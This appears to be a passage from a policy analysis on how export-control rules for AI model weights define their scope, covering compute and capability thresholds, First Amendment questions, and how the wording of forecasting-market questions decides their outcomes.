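US exporters normally classify their own products by comparing them with the entries on the control list. Under 4E091, classifying a model trained with 10^24 operations would have taken minutes. Relying on the exclusion for closed models no better than the best open one was much harder. An exporter could decide for itself whether the exclusion applied only by using the bureau's guidance, or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any existed. *The Parting Blow*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that exporters might find the comparison very difficult, in which case they could ask the bureau.

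BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the bureau's regulations on applications, describes how a company can ask the bureau to classify a product. The company submits technical specifications, recommends a classification and explains its reasoning. If it can't recommend one, it has to say what is ambiguous. The bureau then replies with the number of the control list entry that describes the product, or says that none does. A company can also request an advisory opinion on whether a particular sale needs a licence and is likely to get one, though a favourable opinion doesn't oblige the bureau to grant the licence.

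In May 2026, the regulations on how to ask whether a model is covered still referred to "an average of widely used benchmarks", whereas 4E091 referred to an aggregate. An average is only one kind of aggregate, and the choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose a closed model scores 90 and 50 on two benchmarks and the best open model scores 68 on both. The closed model has the higher ordinary average, 70 against 68. But if officials use the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together), the open model is ahead, 68 against about 67.

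An official answer helps most when the company has all the facts but doesn't understand the rule. It helps much less when a fact is missing, because the bureau formally classifies an item only if the application includes all relevant facts. The classification also applies to the item as the company described it, so a developer that changes its model every week would have to decide for itself whether last month's classification still applied.

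Chinese exporters also have to classify their own technology. The registration already in force is a filing, not an approval (National Law Review, 2026), so completing it presumably doesn't confirm that a company read the draft list correctly.

### Six invented models

The following models are imaginary, but each resembles a type that developers already build.

- **The spam filter** has a million parameters and learned from emails that people had labelled.
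- **The small open model** has 8 billion parameters and took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Anyone can download it.
- **The sparse model** has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, and it took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It is in eleventh place in a public programming ranking.
- **The frontier model** is closed, has 1.5 trillion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations. It leads several rankings, evaluators have found that it can carry out advanced cyberattacks, and the government has restricted it by name.
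- **The distilled copy** comes from a different company, which bought the frontier model's answers through an API and used them for 40 percent of the training. It has 100 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^24 operations.
- **The biology model** has 7 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^23 operations. Its developer trained it on genetic sequences to predict how mutations affect viruses.

The table shows which models each test covers, ignoring any exclusion for models with published weights or models less advanced than the best open model. The compute test uses 4E091's rule on synthetic data.

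| Test | Spam filter | Small open model | Sparse model | Frontier model | Distilled copy | Biology model | Who holds the fact | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The exporter | Before training |
| At least 10^26 operations | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, but its developer may not know | No | The developer and, for the copy, the frontier model's developer | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards |
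| At least 2 trillion parameters | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | The developer | Before training |
| Dangerous ability | No | Probably not | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Whoever tests the model | After testing |
| In a global top ten at export | No | No | Not yet | Yes | No | Depends which rankings count | The ranking organisations | On the day of export |
| Named by the government | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the rule covers derivatives | No | The government | When it announces the name or sends a letter |

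Eight of the 36 verdicts are uncertain or could easily change, and four of those are in the row for dangerous abilities. None are in the rows for blanket scope or the number of parameters. Those two tests aren't necessarily the best, though, since blanket scope covers the spam filter and the parameter test misses the frontier model.

The sparse model is the clearest example of how a model's coverage can change even if the model itself does not. If a rival withdraws its product, the sparse model moves up to tenth place. Copies that customers already have would remain lawful under the Chinese draft, but a corrected version or a fresh copy of the weights would be a new export, so the developer would have to check the rankings before each delivery.

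The order of steps in Chinese licensing makes this worse. For technology that is already restricted, a company needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it starts substantive negotiations, and then an export licence, according to National Law Review. A developer would therefore need to know at the start of the talks where its model will rank at the end of them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that a model outside the top ten enters it. The chance that this happens at least once during six months of talks is:

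1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26 percent

The drafters could solve most of this by using the rank on the day the company applies, or by publishing an official ranking twice a year that applies until the next one.

The developer of the distilled copy needs to know the frontier model's training compute, which only a competitor knows. An official request to the bureau might not help. The bureau could have the figure from an earlier licence application, but it keeps such information confidential. It could perhaps answer "covered" without giving the figure, but that would still tell the applicant that the competitor's model was probably above the threshold.

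Whether a capability threshold covers the biology model depends on a test result that nobody has yet. A small laboratory may not be able to run such a test, because it needs specialists and perhaps a secure facility. With a compute threshold, the developer would know before training. The model is clearly above the threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set for such models, although that threshold would also cover many harmless models.

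A dangerous ability may also be discovered only after a model is exported. If the rule covers any model that has the ability, the developer broke the law when it sent the file, even though nobody knew about the ability then, and it could face a civil fine. It would be fairer to cover only abilities that the developer knew about or should have found with a specified test. The rule would then have to require testing, because otherwise a developer could stay within the law by not testing.

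### Cloud hosts, buyers and fine-tuners

A company other than the developer may transfer a model, and that company usually knows less about the model than the developer does. Under the 2025 US rule, a cloud company that trained a covered model for certain foreign-owned customers could also have been held responsible if the customer then exported the weights without a licence. ArentFox Schiff thought this might greatly expand the reach of export controls, because it affected training services provided inside the United States.

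A cloud host can at least calculate an upper limit on a run's compute. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days and each can perform 10^15 operations a second, the total cannot exceed 7.8 × 10^25 operations, however efficiently the customer uses them, so this run alone will not reach 10^26. But the host doesn't know whether the customer started from a model trained elsewhere, or whether the training data came from a rival's chatbot. A customer could also split a run between two hosts so that each saw only half.

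Buyers can count a model's parameters, N, from its file, which makes a size test easy to apply. Estimating training compute with the formula C ≈ 6ND also requires the number of training tokens, D, which the file doesn't show. Two dense models with 400 billion parameters would have files of the same size, but training would take about 4.8 × 10^25 operations for one trained on 20 trillion tokens and about 1.1 × 10^26 for one trained on 45 trillion.

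Buyers also take a risk if they don't find out whether a model is covered. US rules forbid anyone to resell or use an item they know was exported illegally, and knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Buyers in other industries commonly ask the manufacturer for a product's classification in writing. A rule on model weights could require developers to supply a written classification with the file.

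Fine-tuners need to know how much compute was used to train the original model to work out whether their own version is covered. The European Commission gives companies that can't estimate this figure a fallback limit, which is easy to use but can be far too strict. A government could instead publish a list of models it considers above the threshold and promise not to penalise anyone except the original developer for relying on it. Officials would have to keep the list up to date, and it would reveal something about the compute of closed models, but even a small fine-tuning company could check it quickly.

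### Whether a licence restricts speech

Definite rules also matter because of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A law that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and courts treat such laws with great suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a film censorship board, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), which concerned permits for marches, it required narrow, objective and definite standards. Without such standards, an official could refuse a permit because he dislikes the applicant, and a court would struggle to tell. If model weights are speech, an export licence for them may need the same safeguards.

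The argument that they are speech goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him share its source code or a paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a trial court and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate court review.

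CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech, AI Firms Should Move* (2026) applies the case to the order against Anthropic, arguing that code is speech and AI models are code, so the government may not control AI models. The article omits that the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and that the government settled before the court could rule again (Rozenshtein, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, 2024). The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

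Rozenshtein also rejects the second step, because the panel ruled only on source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read. Model weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't understand without running the model or analysing it with a computer. He thinks the weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

Rozenshtein distinguishes weights from scientific data, much of which is also unreadable but still protected when published, because people mainly use weights to run a model and rarely to describe the world. He allows for exceptions, such as someone posting weights to protest regulation, but thinks the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more speech than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order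 against distributing it.

This reply is persuasive for weights but weaker for access. Users of Claude Fable 5 received text in ordinary language, and a ban on access stopped some people in the United States from getting it. *The Once and Future Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that lawyers need a better case than "code is speech" and that it should matter a lot that these are *language* models. The government would answer that it restricted a tool for cyberattacks, not an opinion. No court decided the question in 2026.

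In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, since clear standards, deadlines and access to a judge would help exporters even if the courts eventually agreed with Rozenshtein. However, officials would be less free to refuse a licence on a suspicion they couldn't explain in public.

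A precise scope clause does not by itself prevent officials from favouring one company over another. Under 4E091, a developer could tell fairly exactly which weights needed a licence, but applications for most countries faced a presumption of denial, and the rule did not specify what would overcome it. A definite threshold therefore needs equally definite grounds for granting or refusing a licence.

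Anyone who sues on these grounds would probably do better by challenging how the rules apply to a particular model than by attacking the whole system. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the US ban on bypassing copyright locks was invalid in all cases. According to Pillard's opinion, the plaintiffs had abandoned their narrower claims about their own work.

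### Precision and evasion

Some officials may prefer a vague rule because a precise one shows companies how to get around it. The history of chip controls supports this concern. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips above certain limits on processing performance and the speed of connections to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections, in China. The government had to change the limits a year later to cover the A800.

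But the A800 shows the danger of choosing the wrong measure at least as much as the danger of setting a precise limit. The chip was still very useful for training AI, so the limit on connection speed did not track what the government cared about. If a limit does track it, a company that stays below the limit has done what the government wanted. A developer concedes little by keeping its model just below 2 trillion parameters, but makes a real concession if it genuinely removes the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

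Vagueness does deter companies, but it may deter the wrong ones. Suppose a company cares only about money and exports a model if the gain, G, exceeds the expected penalty, which is the fine, F, multiplied by the probability, p, of having to pay it. It will export if:

p < G / F

If the fine is $100 million and the rule is so vague that every exporter sees a 10 percent chance of paying it, the expected fine is $10 million. A company that would earn $5 million from exporting a harmless translation model keeps it at home, while a company that would earn $20 million from exporting a dangerous model goes ahead. Their decisions depend on how profitable the models are rather than how dangerous. With a clear rule and reliable enforcement, the first company would face no risk of a fine and the second would face an almost certain one.

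Real companies also worry about prison and their reputations, so a vague rule may stop more dangerous exports than this calculation suggests. But a vague rule also makes prosecution harder, since a defendant can argue that it honestly read the rule another way. A large developer can also ask an official what the rule covers, which a small one often can't. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi discusses the White House's informal limits on access to an earlier Mythos model and cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson's argument that arbitrary, informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders.

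Drafters can block many evasions without making the threshold itself vague. The rule on synthetic data in 4E091 was an attempt to do this with a second number. US export regulations also prohibit actions taken with intent to evade them. A company that split a covered model into two files and called each half a separate product would probably violate that prohibition, but one that trained a smaller model would not.

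The government can keep the power to restrict a particular model by letter if it poses a danger that the rule's drafters did not foresee. The company learns from the letter that its model is covered before it has to comply, so it gets fair notice, though not much time. Other exporters could keep using the published threshold, but their confidence in it would depend on how often officials sent such letters and whether they explained them.

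## How the wording decides forecasting questions

Forecasters need to know afterwards whether a predicted restriction happened, unlike developers, who need to know beforehand whether a rule covers their models.

On a forecasting website, one person asks a question such as "Will the United States restrict exports of AI models before 2027?", and others estimate the probability or bet on the answer. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, a resolver, usually the question's author or a member of the site's staff, compares the facts with written resolution criteria and declares the answer Yes or No. The website then scores the forecasts or pays the winners. It can also annul a question, so that no forecast on it counts. Metaculus annulled a question by Lawrence (2023) about controlled chips exported to China, for all three dates it asked about.

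The resolver of a forecasting question works from public sources, such as official publications, company statements and the news. An agency can also demand a developer's training records, test the model in a secure laboratory and consult its own letters. A scope clause that works well for an agency can therefore be nearly useless in a forecasting question.

Small differences in the criteria can also change the forecast greatly. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a yearly forecasting contest, wondered what would count as a song created by AI and gave estimates from 5 to 80 percent depending on the definition.

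### "Trained AI models" and "generative AI software"

Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* offered seven possible answers, which differed by destination or licensing. In December 2024, forecasters gave an 89 percent chance to a denial for some entities, 85 percent to a denial for up to 99 countries and 10 percent to a denial for 100 or more. The four stricter answers, such as a denial for everyone outside the United States with some licensing, each got 3 to 5 percent. None of the answers distinguished between types of model, such as a leading chatbot and a spam filter, although they were listed under the heading "Restriction scope".

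The US rule on model weights, published a few weeks later, set a presumption of denial for far more than 100 countries. If that counts as a denial, the rule matched an answer to which forecasters had given a probability of only 10 percent. But officials could still have granted a licence, so the rule might instead match one of the stricter answers that allowed licensing. Forecasters who correctly expected a restriction could therefore score well or badly depending on what "deny" meant.

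A second question, Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, also had a deadline at the end of 2025. The word "some" makes the condition on models very easy to meet, since a control on a single image generator would be enough. Seventy-four forecasters put the probability at 75 percent in January 2025. It was still 65 percent that autumn, according to a list of related questions beside *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024).

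By autumn the government had already issued a rule on model weights and announced that it would not enforce the rule. Forecasters were probably largely estimating how the resolver would read "software" and "enact". US export law treats software and technology as separate categories, and the rule's entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, is classified as technology (E), not software (D). A resolver who used the legal terms could say that the rule didn't control software.

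If g is the chance that the resolver reads the criteria generously enough to count the existing rule, and there is a 5 percent chance of a new control that would count on any reading, then:

P(Yes) = g + 0.05(1 − g)

A forecast of 65 percent implies that g is about 63 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows how someone forecasting government policy can end up forecasting the resolver's decision instead.

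The background text may have added to the confusion. Manifold's *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, first states that US law "does have" export controls on powerful generative AI services, then concludes that companies can sell these services worldwide. The author presumably left out a "not", but a literal reader would think that such controls had existed since 2023.

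### Questions about frontier models

Other authors limit their questions to the most advanced models. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, asked whether controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development" would take effect between 4 November 2025 and 31 July 2026. Controls on weights, computing power or cloud access could all count, under several conditions:

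- The text of the regulation had to identify AI models, weights or training as something it controlled.
- The controls had to be aimed at models near the frontier, "not all AI systems generally".
- They had to apply broadly, and not only to a single country or entity.
- They had to be legally enforceable, and a public source such as an official announcement or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, had to confirm them.

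The second condition excludes blanket restrictions. A law like Senator Hawley's bill, which covers nearly all software, would restrict every frontier model but might not count because it isn't aimed at them. The third condition excludes a letter to one company, however powerful its model is. A resolver can check both conditions without knowing any model's training compute, because the criteria mention a computational threshold only as an example of how a rule might define the frontier.

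The RAND Forecasting Initiative's earlier question, *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, resolved No, and the crowd's last forecast for Yes was 5 percent. The question covered controls on chips, cloud access and model weights that took effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. The January rule could not count because it was the starting point, and for model weights the criteria required an "expansion or modification" of ECCN 4E091. The department announced within those dates, in May 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. Although this could be called a modification, it loosened controls, and the first line of the criteria requires new or expanded ones.

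Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* resolved No in August 2025. Its creator incorrectly wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security had rescinded the rule in May. The rule stayed legally in effect until November 2026. The No resolution still holds up because the criteria also allowed it if the government materially reduced enforcement, and the creator added that not enforcing the controls at all would meet that test.

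RAND took the opposite approach in its later question. A rule would count as implemented if its effective date fell within the forecast period, even if the government delayed enforcement until after the period ended. Either choice is reasonable as long as forecasters know which one applies.

Manifold's *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* is worded more loosely. The question is whether the United States will create a policy by 2028 to control exports of frontier models, defined as models with highly general capabilities above "a certain threshold" or trained with a certain compute budget. One commenter argued that the January 2025 rule should already resolve it Yes. The copy of the question with that comment showed a probability of 77 percent, so traders evidently didn't consider it settled.

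The question's example of a compute budget is "as much compute as $1 billion can buy today". Suppose that an Nvidia A100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40 percent of its top speed. It would perform about 4.5 × 10^17 operations an hour, so $1 billion would buy roughly 2.2 × 10^26, about twice the threshold in 4E091. At $1 an hour, the same budget would buy twice as much. "Today" presumably means the day the question was written, but it could be read as the day the rule appears, when chips may be much cheaper. This ambiguity matters little because "e.g." makes the billion dollars only an illustration.

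A third definition comes from a 2023 workshop on AI policy that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Participants gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would have both API restrictions and export controls on language models by 2027. They defined export controls as making it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language model "more powerful than some stated level". 4E091 would not meet this definition because it exempted published weights, so the workshop's forecast concerned a very different policy from the January 2025 rule.

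Phrases that compare models with a well-known product also go out of date. A Manifold question about countries that ban advanced AI defines it to include systems "comparable to GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March 2023. The phrase described frontier models at the time, but by 2026 it described many ordinary ones.

### Forecasts after the June order

The order against Anthropic led to several similar questions. The table shows their probabilities around mid-2026, all for the end of that year. Five questions are from Manifold and one is from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

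| Question | What would count | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* | A new binding US restriction on any US company's model, except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 52% |
| Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* | A legal order by any government, on security or safety grounds | 40% |
| Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* | A statute or final rule with mandatory duties for models as capable as Mythos 5 | 35% |
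| Manifold's *Will any OpenAI models be restricted to US in 2026?* | An OpenAI model limited to the United States by law or policy | 24% |
| Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* | A delay or withdrawal because of US government demands | 20% |
| FutureSearch's *Another frontier lab gets export order* | A US order against another developer's deployed model, comparable to the one in June | 12% |

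Some of the differences come from the wording. The first question would count an order against one of Anthropic's other models, a general rule, or a ban on serving a single model to China. FutureSearch would count one of these only if it amounted to a comparable order against another developer. It argued that the June order was a last resort against a company in an unusually hostile relationship with the government, while other developers cooperated. One trading bot on Manifold put the probability for the first question near 70 percent, on the grounds that the criteria were so broad that a single routine rule on models could meet them.

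The wording can't fully explain the prices. The question that requires a legal order had twice the price of the one about demands, even though an order is harder to obtain. The order question also covered xAI and foreign governments, which may have raised its price, but both markets were small, and a few bets can move a small market's price a long way.

A question posted on two sites with the same criteria gives some idea of how much forecasts vary for reasons other than wording. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent in July 2026 with 820 forecasters. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which resolves the same way as the Metaculus question, stood at 37 percent with hardly any trading. The two forecasts differ by 16 points, although they may come from different days.

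That question's criteria also include a scope clause, under which a safety requirement counts only if the law imposes it because of a model's general capability level or its status as a general-purpose model. It is unclear whether a requirement triggered by a compute threshold would qualify. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the threshold in the 2025 rule as a proxy for capability, and a resolver could accept a similar law on that basis. A stricter resolver could decide that the law imposed the requirement because of compute rather than capability.

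OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June shows why it matters whether an action is binding. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the limits to a government request. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, describes government pressure. For a customer abroad, a request had the same effect as an order. But the question about a government mandate excludes voluntary compliance, even if the company cites the government's findings as its reason, so this release would not have counted. It might have counted under the question about demands.

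Long criteria can also contain mistakes. The question on OpenAI and xAI is meant to count a restriction that the government lifts within 72 hours and the company describes as an error, but the sentence providing for this is in the list of things that do not qualify. The words "still count" make the intention fairly clear, though a trader who had bet on No could argue that such a restriction does not qualify.

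### Three events under eight wordings

The table applies eight of these wordings to three real events: the US rule of January 2025, the letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, and China's draft catalogue of October 2026. All the verdicts are hypothetical because they ignore closing dates and, for the Chinese draft, replace "US" with "China" and American institutions with Chinese ones. The two real outcomes that bear directly on the January rule were both No, on RAND's earlier question and on whether Trump would maintain the controls.

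Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events for real money, has a question about bills that restrict products using large language models. Limits on the number of parameters would count, as would a ban on selling such products to foreign customers. The restriction has to be specific, so an ordinary embargo on all exports to one country would not count, but a ban on exporting AI software to China would.

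| Wording | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "trained AI models" | Yes, but unclear for which destinations | Probably | Not yet; yes if adopted |
| Metaculus, "some generative AI software" | Unclear, since weights were listed as technology | Unclear whether a letter "enacts" anything | Not yet; probably if adopted, as it includes source code |
| RAND, frontier models | Yes | No, only one company | Not yet; yes if adopted |
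| Manifold, frontier models by 2028 | Probably | Unclear, since it stated no threshold | Not yet; yes if adopted |
| Manifold, further directives | Only if a US model was above the threshold | Yes, if one ignores the exclusion of these two models | Not yet; yes if adopted |
| Manifold, "Mythos+" models | No, based on compute and not on dangerous abilities | No, excluded by name | Not yet; unclear if adopted |
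| Kalshi, bills on language models | No, an agency's rule | No, a letter | No, a ministry's catalogue |
| Metaculus workshop, ban on open-sourcing | No, published weights exempt | No, no stated level | No, since developers could still publish |

The January rule and the June letter get the same clear answer only in the last three rows, where neither counts. RAND's wording separates them most sharply. It counts the January rule, which the government never enforced, but not the June letter, which took two models offline worldwide. That is fine for forecasting general policy, but it would badly mislead a company that wanted to know whether its access to a US model was safe.

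The criteria in the row on further directives require a new restriction on some US company's model. Whether the January rule meets them depends on whether any American closed model had reached 10^26 operations when the rule took effect, which developers keep private. If none had, the rule restricted no existing model and does not meet the criteria.

A question's outcome can also depend on the kind of legal document issued. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the January rule was an interim rule, on which the bureau invited comments before issuing a final one. The question on Mythos+ models requires a "final, binding rule". An interim rule can bind companies for years without becoming final, so it makes sense that the question on further directives lists both interim and final rules.

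The registration duty already in force makes questions about China's draft harder to resolve. A resolver might call the duty an export control, but it requires no approval, so someone who predicted a "restriction" could fairly object.

### How 40 percent becomes 12 percent

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a government will impose some restriction on transferring AI models next year. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the restriction will meet a question's threshold wording, for example by covering models trained with at least 10^26 operations. If the restriction meets that wording too, there is a 50 percent chance that it will be general and not limited to one company. The probability of a general restriction that fits the threshold wording is:

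0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.12

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 60% |
| A restriction that doesn't fit the threshold wording | 16% |
| A restriction that fits but applies to one company | 12% |
| A restriction that fits and is general | 12% |

The forecaster should therefore answer 40 percent to a question about any restriction, 24 percent if the question also requires the threshold wording, and 12 percent if it requires the restriction to be general as well. All three forecasts follow from the same view of the government. If a newspaper reported both the first and the third as the chance of "AI export controls", it would look as if two forecasters disagreed.

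Each estimate has to be conditional on the earlier ones. Many restrictions on a single company will name its models, while a rule with a compute threshold will usually apply to every developer. Multiplying three unconditional estimates would ignore this relationship. If four-fifths of the restrictions that meet the threshold wording are general, the calculation should use that fraction, which gives 19 percent, even if only half of all restrictions are general.

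Forecasting sites can post questions about the conditional steps directly, but most of the forecasts may end up annulled. Metaculus used *US restricts compute before 2026?* as the condition for a pair of forecasts about when AI would be able to develop AI software. The condition resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the forecasts that assumed a restriction. In the example above, there is a 60 percent chance that every forecast about what a restriction would look like would be annulled.

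The rough size of these numbers matters more than their exact values. Forecasters often focus on whether a government will act and spend little time on the question's criteria. Here, two conditions that each look fairly easy to meet together reduce the probability by more than two-thirds.

### "Any", "all" and a compute threshold

A question about restricting any AI model can resolve Yes on something trivial. If officials refuse a licence to sell one face recognition program to one buyer, they have restricted the transfer of a trained AI model. Existing sanctions restrict such transfers every day, which is why the question on further directives has a long list of exclusions for them. A Manifold question on AI chips would resolve Yes on any formal action by the Bureau of Industry and Security that affects export controls on the chips, even an advisory opinion. It stood at 75 percent, but a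 Yes would be little evidence of whether policy had changed.

A question that counts only restrictions on all AI models would resolve No almost every year, including years in which governments imposed severe controls on the leading models. Even S. 321 and the broadest embargoes don't cover all models. A forecaster could score well by answering 1 percent each time without learning anything about AI policy.

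Many questions contain neither word, and readers interpret them differently. Manifold's *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight* required politicians to call for a ban on open-weight models. A commenter asked whether a ban above a certain compute or capability threshold would count. Another joked that otherwise someone would have to call for a ban on AlexNet, an image recognition model from 2012 that is tiny by current standards. The author replied that a politician who wanted no more releases at the level of GPT-4 and above should count. That answer is sensible, but it appeared in the comments, and the author also promised to resolve the question by the letter of the criteria, which mention no threshold.

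A compute threshold makes a question's meaning precise, but the resolver may lack the facts to answer it. The resolver can answer a question about a rule's text, such as "Will the United States publish a rule that covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations?", by reading the rule. A question about a rule's effect, such as "Will the United States restrict a model trained with at least 10^26 operations?", requires knowing the training compute of a particular model. For the June letter, the answer would depend on the training compute of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has not published.

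A question that asks only whether a restriction's text sets a compute threshold would resolve No even if a government restricted every leading model by name, capability or number of parameters without mentioning compute. A threshold in a forecasting question should therefore describe the models that matter to the forecaster, whatever test the government uses to cover them.

Secret rules make a question hard to resolve under almost any wording. In its question on transfers and in *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?*, Metaculus offered "Deny all, secret or no new licenses" as one answer. If a government keeps its licences secret, a resolver can't tell whether it issues some or none. Putting both in one answer avoids that problem, but the resolver still has to find out about the denial.

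The API question also shows how much a closing date matters. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?* (2023) gave a 35 percent chance that some entities would be denied access. By late 2025 they gave 4 percent, and a related question, Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), was at 1.9 percent. Less than six months after the deadline, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two models. The low forecasts may still have been reasonable, since they covered only the few weeks left before the deadline.

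### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters often check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but refuses to make judgements. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will the United States restrict powerful AI models?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "powerful" means. "Will the United States restrict a model trained with at least 10^26 operations?" does much better, since the clairvoyant knows how many operations were used to train every model.

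Passing the clairvoyance test isn't enough, because the resolver doesn't have a clairvoyant's knowledge. A good question also needs a public source for each fact it depends on, and a rule for how to resolve the question if that source is missing. Three drafts of one question show how much these requirements add.

**Draft 1.** Will the United States restrict the transfer of any AI model in 2027?

Under this short draft, the January rule and the June letter would probably both count, but so would a refused licence for a face recognition program. To resolve the question, the clairvoyant would also need to be told whether access through an API counts as a transfer and whether a request that a company obeys counts as a restriction.

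**Draft 2.** Will the United States require a licence in 2027 to export the weights of every AI model trained with at least 10^26 operations?

The clairvoyant could answer this immediately, but the answer would nearly always be No. Although the question is now about frontier models, the word "every" still excludes almost all real rules. Even ECCN 4E091, which uses exactly this threshold, would fail because of its exclusions.

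**Draft 3.** Will a general US restriction on transferring frontier AI models take legal effect in 2027?

- **Action.** A new federal statute, regulation or executive order must prohibit transferring trained models or giving foreigners access to them, or require a licence for either. A duty to report or register transfers is not enough, and neither is a request.
- **Breadth.** The restriction must apply to any developer whose models meet its terms. Orders that name particular companies or models don't count, however many there are.
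- **Partial coverage.** It need not cover every frontier model or every country. Exceptions for open-weight models, allies or US companies don't matter, provided that at least one frontier model could not go to at least ten countries without a licence. Countries under a comprehensive US embargo do not count towards the ten.
- **Frontier model.** This means a general-purpose model trained with at least 10^25 operations. If the rule itself covers general-purpose models above a compute threshold, the resolver needs no estimate for any particular model.
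- **Source for compute.** If the rule uses another test, the resolver looks for one covered model above 10^25 operations. The developer's published figure comes first, then a US government figure, then Epoch AI's central estimate on 31 January 2028. If none exists, a model qualifies if it was in the top ten of LMArena's text ranking on the day the restriction took effect.
- **Unpublished orders.** A secret restriction counts only if, by 31 January 2028, the government confirms its terms or two established news organisations report them after seeing the text. Later disclosures don't change the answer.
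- **Enforcement.** The restriction counts from the day it takes legal effect, even if companies have longer to comply, officials never enforce it or a court later strikes it down. Proposals don't count.

The table tests the drafts against the same three events, again ignoring dates and replacing "US" with "China" where necessary.

| Event | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule | Yes | No | Yes |
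| June 2026 letter | Probably | No | No |
| China's draft, before adoption | Unclear, because of the registration duty | No | No |
| China's draft, if adopted unchanged | Yes | No, models that are already public are exempt | Yes |

The third draft sets the threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 because outside estimates of training compute are so rough that the threshold should not fall among the models people will argue about. The leading US models are probably well above 10^25. The largest Chinese models exceed it by only about a factor of two, so a version of the question about Chinese models might need a lower threshold.

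The LMArena fallback is cruder, because users' votes measure popularity as well as ability. But it gives the resolver a definite answer on a set date, and it applies only when nobody has published a figure or an estimate. Its main weakness is that LMArena might close or change its ranking method before that date. A question writer worried about this could name a second ranking or let the resolver annul the question.

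A forecaster who used only the third draft would miss the June letter, which did far more to restrict access than the rule of January 2025. A second question would fix this by keeping the same criteria but also counting orders that name one company or model. The clause on unpublished orders would then matter much more, since the Commerce Department doesn't publish its letters. If forecasters gave 12 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second, the 18-point difference would be their estimate of the chance that the government restricts individual companies without adopting a general rule.
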